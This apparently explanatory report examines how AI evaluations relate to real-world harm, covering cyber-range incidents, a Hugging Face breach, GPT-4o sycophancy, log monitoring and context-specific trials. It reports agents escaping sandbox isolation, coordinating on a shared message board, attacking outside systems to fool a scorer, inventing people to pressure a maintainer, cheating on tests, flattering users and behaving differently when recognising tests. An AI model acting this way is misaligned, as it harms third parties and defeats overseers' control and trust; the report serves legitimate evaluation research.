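AISI had a similar incident. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents with open internet access tried to solve a cyber range. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

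Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are weak evidence about how often each model would misbehave, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The Medicare and British cases are harder to compare with scores. Australia's prime minister confirmed the Medicare intrusion in late September but attributed it only to an OpenAI agent. The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had the most visible effect on the public. On the fifth day, millions of benefit recipients still couldn't use many of its online services, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The attack was reportedly AI-assisted, but by early December the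 government hadn't said who was responsible. We don't know what the AI contributed, so we can't treat the lost services as a measure of harm from a particular model.

### How a test became an attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. The breach began when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without the filters used in its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

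The agents got around both restrictions through a shared service that supplied them with software. They used it as a message board and, from 8 July, to reach the internet. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

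There had been earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents in training had started leaving one another notes on the same service, and some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the responders advised that it didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another way out within days. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes these events as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

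Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they worked.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored and how to fool the scorer. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, so they didn't need an answer key. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), explained the attack as a search for answers to the test, and OpenAI's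 technical report gives a similar explanation.

OpenAI wasn't running that check. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined to help the group find a way to cheat.

METR's account is more detailed on this point than OpenAI's, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They couldn't run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report.

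### What the scores had predicted

The scores had correctly indicated that models could carry out a long attack without human help. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so outsiders had no score for it. They could still infer from AISI's results that the best models of the time were probably capable of such an attack.

Even so, the scores could understate the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet Sol agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July using credentials and methods that other agents had shared. METR concluded that the agents achieved things together that similar agents probably couldn't have achieved alone. Zero Energy and Hugging Face's systems had different defences, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still weakens any claim that a model is safe because it fails a hard range when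 working alone. In real use, it may get help from people or stronger models.

The scores gave no indication of whether an agent would attack without authorisation, because the testers had ordered the models to attack.

AISI published more relevant evidence on 21 July, after the Hugging Face breach but four days before its own incident began. It had counted how often models cheated in its cyber tests, which meant taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach their goal. All five models tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop reports that in one case AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

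These results were a good warning that agents might ignore the limits of a task. They also cast doubt on capability scores, because a model that cheats successfully can appear more skilled than it is. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to prevent this and says that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

After the July incidents, AISI tested for unauthorised attacks in a simulation. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI had switched off the filters that normally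 block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two newer models in the opposite order to AISI's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes company figures in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Propensity is the right thing to test, but these results apply only to the situations that the testers created. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

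The scores also couldn't show whether a particular test environment would contain the agents, because that depends on the environment's security. But they gave evaluators a reason to check, since a model that can find unknown flaws in a company's network may also find them in the software that confines it. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. By the time of the Zero Energy tests, it had turned internet access off.

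### Two readings of the events

Supporters of capability tests can reasonably claim that these events vindicate the tests. Tests of whether an AI system could break into a network without human help were speculative when researchers began designing them. According to AISI, the large jumps in scores in April 2026 prompted international warnings to prepare. By July, agents had broken into a real company's systems without human direction.

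The other interpretation is that the attacks resulted mainly from the test settings. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted its agents' internet access. With the filters also switched off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. According to OpenAI's account of AISI's tests, the task instructions listed some systems as out of scope but didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

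OpenAI provides further evidence that the setting matters. After the breach, it created a test of how often agents attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the agents had the instructions and supporting software used in OpenAI's products. If that result holds up, laboratory tests could greatly overstate how often customers' agents attack such systems. However, the result favours OpenAI's own products, so independent replication would be valuable.

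The setting can't fully explain the attacks. AISI found that some agents attacked real targets even when they had all the information they needed to solve the task properly. In its later simulation, attack rates for the three OpenAI models ranged from 0% to 29.2%, so the choice of model mattered too.

The events support using capability scores to decide which models need stronger containment and closer monitoring, but not to forecast how many intrusions will follow. The same model can behave very differently under different instructions and with different access, which makes such forecasts unreliable. Murray and colleagues' expert estimates of cyber risk would not have covered several of these cases, because the estimates concerned criminals who choose to attack.

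A developer can improve the setting only while it controls the model. According to AISI, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on its narrow cyber tasks in June 2026 as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. If that gap of about four months persists, attackers will soon be able to use their own machines to run models that match today's best scores, without a company's filters or monitoring. Defenders also benefit from models without these restrictions. When Hugging Face investigated the July breach, it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because the safeguards on leading American models interfered with its work.

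## What records of deployed systems show that tests miss

Harm from an ordinary conversation often leaves no trace outside the chat, unlike a break-in, which leaves traces on the victim's computers. Bengio and colleagues argue that researchers have to examine systems in use to close the evaluation gap. As evidence of the gap, they cite the experiment with warm models mentioned earlier and a study of a medical phone agent, though neither is clearly a record of a product in public use.

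### The studies behind the evaluation gap

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) compared five models, including GPT-4o, with versions trained to be warmer. *Nature* published the paper in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. To train the warm versions, the researchers rewrote each chatbot reply in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then gave the original and warm versions the same questions.

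The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap widened when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings or a mistaken belief.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
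| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which Bengio and colleagues repeat, but these averages are below that range or near the bottom of it.

On MMLU and GSM8K, the warm versions did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused AdvBench's harmful requests at similar rates. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct replies instead, the change in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. So the warmth probably caused most of the errors, rather than the extra training.

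The study of warm models doesn't show that some harms surface only during deployment, although Bengio and colleagues infer this. The models made their errors on test questions, and no member of the public used them. A developer that ran only MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench would have missed the problem, but one that also ran MedQA or TruthfulQA could have found it before release.

The medical study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, comes from Hippocratic AI, which sells an AI agent that phones patients about matters such as follow-up care. The study's first author, Meenesh Bhimani, is the company's co-founder and chief medical officer. More than 6,200 American nurses and doctors helped evaluate over 307,000 calls with four successive versions of the agent. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the latest.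 The rate of severe safety concerns rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%.

According to Bengio and colleagues, this study found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real interactions. But the study's abstract compares versions of the agent with one another and gives no benchmark scores. It is also unclear whether the callers were patients. Hippocratic AI describes the calls as "real patient calls" on its *Clinical Research* page, but on its *Built For Trust* page it counts clinicians' test calls, now more than 725,000, separately from over 200 million real interactions. The number of clinicians involved suggests that the study's 307,000 calls were test calls.

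A rate of 0.00% is compatible with many severe errors across 200 million interactions. Suppose a quarter of the 307,000 calls tested the latest version and none contained a severe error. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the severe error rate would be about 1 in 26,000. At that rate, 200 million interactions would include nearly 8,000 severe errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

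OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is better evidence that tests can miss problems that users then encounter. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

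OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users, but also questions about suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Approval ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
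| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of its release process. The testers who had misgivings were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable quantitative results over these testers' impressions.

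The user trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same signal as the training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so a model trained partly to win approval is likely to do well in a trial that measures it.

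By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when metrics look good, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early.

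OpenAI could have tested for this fault, since Ren and colleagues had included a sycophancy benchmark in their 2024 comparison. The case is therefore evidence that the company's testing had a gap, not that tests can't detect this harm. OpenAI's account doesn't estimate how many people the update hurt, so we can't use it to relate a test score to an amount of harm.

### What conversation logs can count

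Developers can search their logs for problems that they didn't think to test for, but nobody can read millions of conversations, and users have a claim to privacy. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) is a system that summarises conversations with Claude using language models. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, outlines the process:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
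2. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters and summarises each cluster.
3. It removes clusters with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, to catch any personal details that remain.
5. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clustering conversations can reveal an unexpected use and roughly how common it is. But removing small clusters to protect privacy also removes rare events. In a sample of a million conversations, a minimum cluster size of 50 would hide any problem that occurs less than once in 20,000 conversations, unless the system grouped it with something more common. Clio's developers also acknowledge that personal details could get past several privacy safeguards, and that a summary could reveal sensitive facts about a community without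 identifying anyone in it.

A developer that knows what problem to look for can estimate how often it occurs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of mental distress. It doesn't give the total number of users, so the last column below applies its shares to the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025.

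| Signs in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, if there are 500 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 350,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 750,000 |

The groups overlap, so we can't add them. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

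OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these estimates a great deal. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and also flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. The company would then report 0.16%, more than twice the true share.

Some signs of risk are also hard to detect in a single message. OpenAI said in a later update that they can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

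### Comparing test results with real traffic

OpenAI's October figures allow a rare comparison between a test and actual use. After updating GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, the company measured the change in real traffic and on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each area. In the table, a poor reply is one that didn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines. The drops in poor replies on the test are calculated from the published scores.

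| Area | Poor replies on the test, before and after | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The tests correctly showed an improvement in all three areas, but they overstated its size in two. The test conversations were unusually difficult, so the results were unlikely to match real traffic closely. Other safeguards that OpenAI introduced at about the same time may also account for part of the improvement in real conversations about suicide.

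A more basic weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to judge its replies, so a mistake in them would affect both sets of results. Even the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

OpenAI published how far the rate of poor replies in real traffic fell, but not the rate itself. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. They can't repeat the analysis either, because only the company has the conversations. If people run a model with published weights on their own computers, even its developer has no record of the conversations.

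### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also differ from real use because models sometimes notice that they are being tested, as in the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research mentioned earlier. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A model can learn to associate evaluation with clues such as an invented company, an unusually tidy set of files, or a moral dilemma that arises too conveniently.

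A model that behaves more cautiously when it detects a test will look safer than it is, while one that treats the situation as fictional may look more dangerous because it does things that it wouldn't do to a real person. Much of the evidence comes from experiments, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

Developers can reduce the problem by replaying real traffic before release. They take past conversations, remove personal details and cut each one off just before a reply by the old model. The new model writes its own reply, and graders compare it with the original. Because real users wrote the messages, they contain fewer signs of a test. If the sample is representative, common requests also appear more often than rare ones, so the error rate is easier to apply to actual use.

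Replay works best for single replies. It can't show how a longer conversation would have developed, because the user might have responded differently to the new model. A model that flatters someone a little more each day could look harmless in each replayed reply. Agents are harder to replay because the developer has to simulate the email accounts, files and websites they use, and the model may recognize the simulation as a test. Past traffic also contains few examples of what people will try once a more capable model is available.

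Replay might not have prevented the release of the GPT-4o update. Graders would probably have found the sycophancy if they had looked for it, but if they had been choosing the reply that users would like best, they might have favored the update, as users in the trial did.

### What incident databases add

Incident databases collect cases in which AI has caused, or appears to have caused, harm. They can include harm that never appears in the developer's logs. For example, a victim of fraud may never have used the model that wrote the fraudulent message, and someone who follows bad medical advice may fall ill days after closing the chat.

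A case reaches a database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and reports it. Dramatic events are more likely to be noticed than small losses spread over many people. We can't infer much about risk from the number of reports unless we know how much people used the system. If reported incidents double while use triples, reported incidents per use have fallen by a third. Reports may also rise only because journalists take more interest in AI.

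Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Several governments have introduced frameworks for reporting incidents, but too recently for anyone to know how useful they will be. To check whether a benchmark predicts harm, researchers would need to know which model was involved in each incident and how much people used that model. The model is often unknown, as it was in the attack on Britain's benefits services.

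Incident reports also come too late for the people already harmed. This delay matters less when a developer can reverse the problem quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, than when the harm is a catastrophe of the kind Shevlane and colleagues want to prevent by testing models before release.

### What would have happened without the model

Logs and incident reports usually don't show what would have happened without the model. The 0.15% of ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent may have been suicidal before they opened the app. Some may have got worse after talking to it, while others may have called a helpline because it suggested one. The logs don't record what these users did next, and even if we knew, we would need to compare them with similar people who hadn't used ChatGPT.

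Developers could answer part of this question with the trials they already run on small groups of users. They could randomly assign people to the old or new version and compare signs of distress, as well as approval ratings, over several weeks. This would show whether an update makes users better or worse off than the previous version, but not whether they would be better off without a chatbot.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. By a standard approximation, the developer would need about 290,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.18%. Together, the two groups would be little more than 0.1% of 500 million weekly users, so a company as large as OpenAI could run the trial, but a small developer or an outside researcher couldn't.

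## What evaluation in a specific context adds and what it costs

A trial that compared signs of distress among users of two versions of ChatGPT would be a context-specific evaluation, because it would measure a specific harm among specific users of a specific product. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) explains how such evaluations complement tests of the model itself.

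### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide safety evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, such as its training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works for them and how it affects them. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment.

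Misinformation is one of their examples. At the capability layer, testers can count how often a model gives false answers. Whether people believe those answers depends on who they are and how the product presents them, so testers need to study users. Whether the answers damage public knowledge also depends on institutions such as fact-checking organisations, so researchers need to look beyond individual users.

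The framework draws on safety engineering. Engineers used to assess a system by checking how each component could fail. That approach works poorly when people and software interact in many ways, because an accident can happen even when every component works as designed.

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once or in any order. For example, economists can forecast a product's effect on jobs before its release by studying similar technologies. But Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations available by October 2023 and found that most covered only the capability layer.

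### A worked example with a benefits chatbot

In this framework, an evaluator chooses a target, turns it into something measurable, measures it and judges the result. For a particular product, this can be expanded into six steps:

1. Name the use, the users and the harm.
2. Choose an outcome to measure and something to compare it with.
3. Collect realistic inputs.
4. Test the whole product, including everything built around the model.
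5. Decide in advance which results would justify a release.
6. Monitor the product after release.

Suppose a city council wants to launch a chatbot that tells residents which welfare benefits they can claim. All the numbers in this example are invented. The council expects 50,000 users a year, a fifth of whom speak limited English. The main harm is that people misunderstand what they can claim, and then miss out on money or have to repay it. The council calls an error serious if it would cost the person at least £500 a year.

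The council measures the share of people who come away with a serious error. It compares the chatbot with its existing website and phone line, which residents would otherwise use.

To get realistic inputs, the council recruits 1,600 residents who ask about their own circumstances in their own words. An adviser separately works out what each person can claim and corrects any mistakes before the person leaves, so nobody loses money by taking part. Half of the participants speak limited English, far more than their share of users, because a smaller group would give too imprecise a result. The council randomly assigns half of each language group to the chatbot and half to the existing services.

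Participants use the finished product, including its translation tool, its search of council documents and its button for reaching a human adviser. Any of these could cause or prevent an error.

The council decides in advance to release the chatbot to a language group only if the 95% interval for that group rules out a rise of more than 8 percentage points in serious errors. With 400 people using each service, a chatbot exactly as good as the existing services would have about an 80% chance of passing. The limit is lenient, but halving it to 4 points would require about four times as many participants.

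| Group | Share of users | Serious errors with existing services | Serious errors with chatbot | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | 80% | 17.5% | 7.5% | -10 (-14.5 to -5.5) |
| Limited English | 20% | 20% | 30% | +10 (+4 to +16) |
| All users, weighted by share | 100% | 18% | 12% | -6 (-9.8 to -2.2) |

The chatbot is better on average, but if the council released it to everyone, fluent speakers would make 4,000 fewer serious errors a year and people with limited English would make 1,000 more. Under its rule, the council releases the chatbot to fluent speakers and sends everyone else to the existing services while it looks for the cause of the extra errors. The transcripts might show a fault that a test of the language model alone would miss. For instance, the translation tool might turn "partner" into "business partner", so that the chatbot leaves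 out a spouse's income.

After the release, advisers phone 200 recent users each month and check what they can claim. At the trial's error rate, the advisers would expect to find about 15 serious errors. The council pauses the chatbot if they find 25 or more, which would happen by chance in about one month in a hundred.

The council also introduces the chatbot district by district, in random order. It can then compare how much money residents claim and have to repay in districts with and without the chatbot. This comparison measures actual losses rather than the mistaken beliefs measured in the trial. It could also reveal wider effects, such as longer phone queues if the council cuts staff because of the chatbot.

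### Does context change the result?

Some of the most direct evidence that context changes the result comes from research on gender bias. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared standard bias tests with realistic writing tasks. It studied links between gender and occupation, the subject of 17% of the tests of unfair representation in the 2023 survey.

In one standard test, models had to identify whom a pronoun refers to in 3,160 sentences about people such as a physician and a secretary. Another measured whether a model was more likely to continue the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", with a male or a female word. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary customers like those product designers use, and short texts for people learning English. Each model wrote at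 least 30 texts per task for each of 40 occupations.

The researchers scored the results in three ways:

- The stereotype score measures how much more often the model follows the usual stereotype about a job than goes against it.
- The neutrality score measures how far the model is from treating men and women as equally likely in each job.
- The skew score measures how far the model favours men overall.

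A model can do badly on two of these three measures and well on the third. Half of the 40 occupations are mostly male and half are mostly female. A model that always gave a job its majority gender, making every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man, would have the worst possible stereotype and neutrality scores but a skew of zero. A model that wrote only about men would have the worst neutrality and skew scores but a stereotype score of zero.

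Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three standard measures. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results for four of Google's Flan-PaLM models were similar. A publisher of children's stories that chose its model by the standard measures would have done no better than by choosing at random.

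The study was small, its models are now old, and it included too few comparisons to rule out a modest relationship. Lum and colleagues also wrote the prompts themselves and measured the gender of the characters, not the effect of the stories on children.

Results on the realistic tasks didn't match one another well either, so replacing a poor general test with one realistic test may not be enough. A developer may need a separate test for each use, because a model that writes fair bedtime stories may still produce biased customer profiles.

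*Safe for Whom?*, a December 2025 paper, asked three models 48 questions about health and money, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without any information about the user and then with a user profile. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which described invented users with low, medium or high vulnerability.

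| Subject and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

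For highly vulnerable users, the profile lowered the average rating by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". The models' order didn't change, although some of the differences between them are tiny. Someone choosing between the three could have used the ratings made without profiles, but would have been misled about whether any of the models was safe for vulnerable people.

In one case, the user was a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia who asked how to lose weight without a gym. The model recommended that she weigh herself once or twice a week and eat less if her weight didn't fall. It advised people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end of its answer.

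A second case is less convincing. A man with credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance, and the model suggested putting it in a savings account while he decided. The researchers object that his debt would cost him more than the savings would earn. But the next step in the model's advice was to pay off expensive debts, including credit cards.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. When o3 had a profile, its instructions allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. This adjustment could explain up to about half of the two-point drop. The researchers didn't check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

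Users could reduce the problem by telling the model more about themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question, starting with those that professionals considered most relevant. For highly vulnerable users, five facts reduced the gap between the two kinds of rating by 49% to 62% in finance, and in health by 35% for Claude and 38% for Gemini. These reductions are substantial, although a gap remained and the paper calls the effect of disclosure minimal.

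In a survey, people said they would mention mostly the same facts that the professionals had chosen, but they may act differently in practice. Participants in the Oxford health trial often left out important symptoms, even though they had them in writing.

### How developers test their own products

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia, between November 2025 and January 2026. Those in industry said they relied on red-teaming, records of how people use a product, and user feedback to test products, rather than on published benchmarks.

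One reason may be that published benchmarks go out of date. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark, and the others had no plans to update theirs. One of them had intended to, but he had little incentive because he never found out whether anyone was using it. Another interviewee said that companies constantly adapt their internal tests.

Five interviewees can't represent the whole industry. Li and colleagues found them mainly through their own professional contacts and social media, and the interviewees may have described their work flatteringly. Still, their accounts fit the earlier finding that most developers who reported safety results in 2024 had used some private test data.

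If this practice is common, outsiders can't examine much of the evidence that is closest to real use. Li and colleagues want companies to publish at least a general description of how they run these tests. That would help readers judge the methods without exposing anyone's conversations, but readers would still have to trust the companies' results.

### Cost and delay

Weidinger and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and cost. Long studies of people in a particular place are at one extreme, and automated benchmarks that developers can run often and cheaply are at the other.

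In the invented example, if each participant costs the council £70 in payments and advisers' time, the trial costs £112,000. It prevents 1,000 serious errors a year among people with limited English, which would have cost them at least £500,000. The same trial would make little sense for a service with 500 users, where it would prevent about ten errors that would have cost users around £5,000. A small service could instead ask an adviser to read 50 conversations.

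Even when a trial is worthwhile overall, the organisation that pays for it may not benefit. The council pays for a trial that saves residents from losses.

Some context-specific tests don't need participants. Lum and colleagues measured bias by counting pronouns in the generated texts, which a computer can do. This method works when the problem is visible in the output, but it wouldn't work for the benefits chatbot, because a correct answer can still mislead the person reading it.

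Evaluators have to define harm before they can measure it. One of the interviewed developers, who worked on mental health, held training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Another thought that such disagreement can reflect real differences between communities. Specifying the users reduces this problem because the standard only has to suit them, though they may still disagree among themselves.

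Trials are also slow, and a developer may replace the model before the results are ready. A council could require its supplier to keep the same version of the model for a fixed period. When a new version arrived, the council could first test it on a short set of recorded cases and repeat the full trial only if the answers had changed in ways that mattered. The short test could miss a new problem, which is another reason to keep phoning users every month.

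Testing can also burden the people it is meant to protect. To find out whether a chatbot fails people with limited English, the council has to ask participants about their language. Questions about disability or immigration status would be more sensitive. Weidinger and colleagues warn that collecting such information can put communities at risk or conflict with their privacy. An independent advice charity could hold the answers and give the council only the totals, but some groups may still prefer not to take part.

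### Comparing models across different uses

Results from different contexts are hard to compare. If a benefits chatbot causes serious errors for 12% of its users and a medical chatbot does so for 8%, we can't conclude that the medical chatbot has the safer model, because the users, the questions and the definitions of harm are all different.

Evaluators can solve part of this problem by testing several models in the same product with the same procedure. The council could randomly assign participants to chatbots built on three different models, rank the models for its own purpose, and choose the best.

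A regulator that wants to compare models across all their uses has a harder task. It could average the results from many contexts, but the average would depend on the weight it gave each one, just as weighting failures by how often people make each request can change which model looks safer. If models rank differently in different uses, as they did in the study of gender bias, no single ranking will be right for every buyer.

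### Unforeseen uses and published weights

A context-specific test covers only the uses somebody thought of. Residents might also ask the benefits chatbot for advice about an eviction, or tell it they are thinking of suicide. Weidinger and colleagues suggest mapping the steps users might take in hypothetical applications, starting with the riskiest. They say this can't replace studying what people do with the product after release.

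General safety benchmarks aren't much better at finding unexpected risks. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 33 tested for new examples of risks that researchers already partly understood, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 34% listed the risks they left out. Records of real use are a more promising way to find unexpected risks.

A developer that publishes a model's weights won't have most of those records, and it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. It can't test every use, so it has to rely more on general tests of what the model can do, including after someone has removed its safeguards. An organisation that uses the model can still test it in its own context. A council that builds its chatbot on published weights can run the same trial as one that rents a model from OpenAI, with the advantage that nobody else can change its copy.

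### Who should run the tests

The developer of a general model knows little about benefits law in a particular city. The city's council knows the law and the residents but may not know much about the model's weaknesses, which is a good reason for the two to divide the work of evaluation.

Weidinger and colleagues give model developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities and say the companies building products are best placed to study how people use those products. Governments and other outside organisations are often best placed to evaluate effects on society. The roles can overlap. A company such as OpenAI, which makes both the model and the product, would be responsible for testing capabilities and studying use.

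In the example, the developer could publish the model's error rates on written questions in several languages. The company that built the chatbot could test the translation tool and the search system. The council could run the trial with an advice charity, and a national agency could compare the results across cities.

Some tests need evaluators who don't work for the developer. If a developer trains its model to do well on a test, the test becomes a poor measure of anything else, so an outside evaluator may need to keep the test secret. Independence also matters in judging what error rate is acceptable, because the people who will live with the errors have a strong claim to a say in it.

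### Using general tests to decide where to look

Evaluators can't run a large trial for every use, but they can use cheap general tests to help choose which trials to run. Weidinger and colleagues recommend running these tests early and publishing the results, so that companies can decide whether a model suits their purpose. They point out that the same rate of factual errors may be acceptable in a tool for creative writing but not in one that provides news.

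The benefits council could start with 300 written questions in English and several other languages, each containing all the facts needed to answer it. If the model got 40% of them wrong in every language, the council could reject it without recruiting anyone for a trial. If it got 6% wrong in English but 20% wrong in Somali, the council would know to recruit more Somali speakers for the trial. If it did well in every language, the council would still need the trial, because the written questions don't test whether residents supply the right facts or understand the answers.

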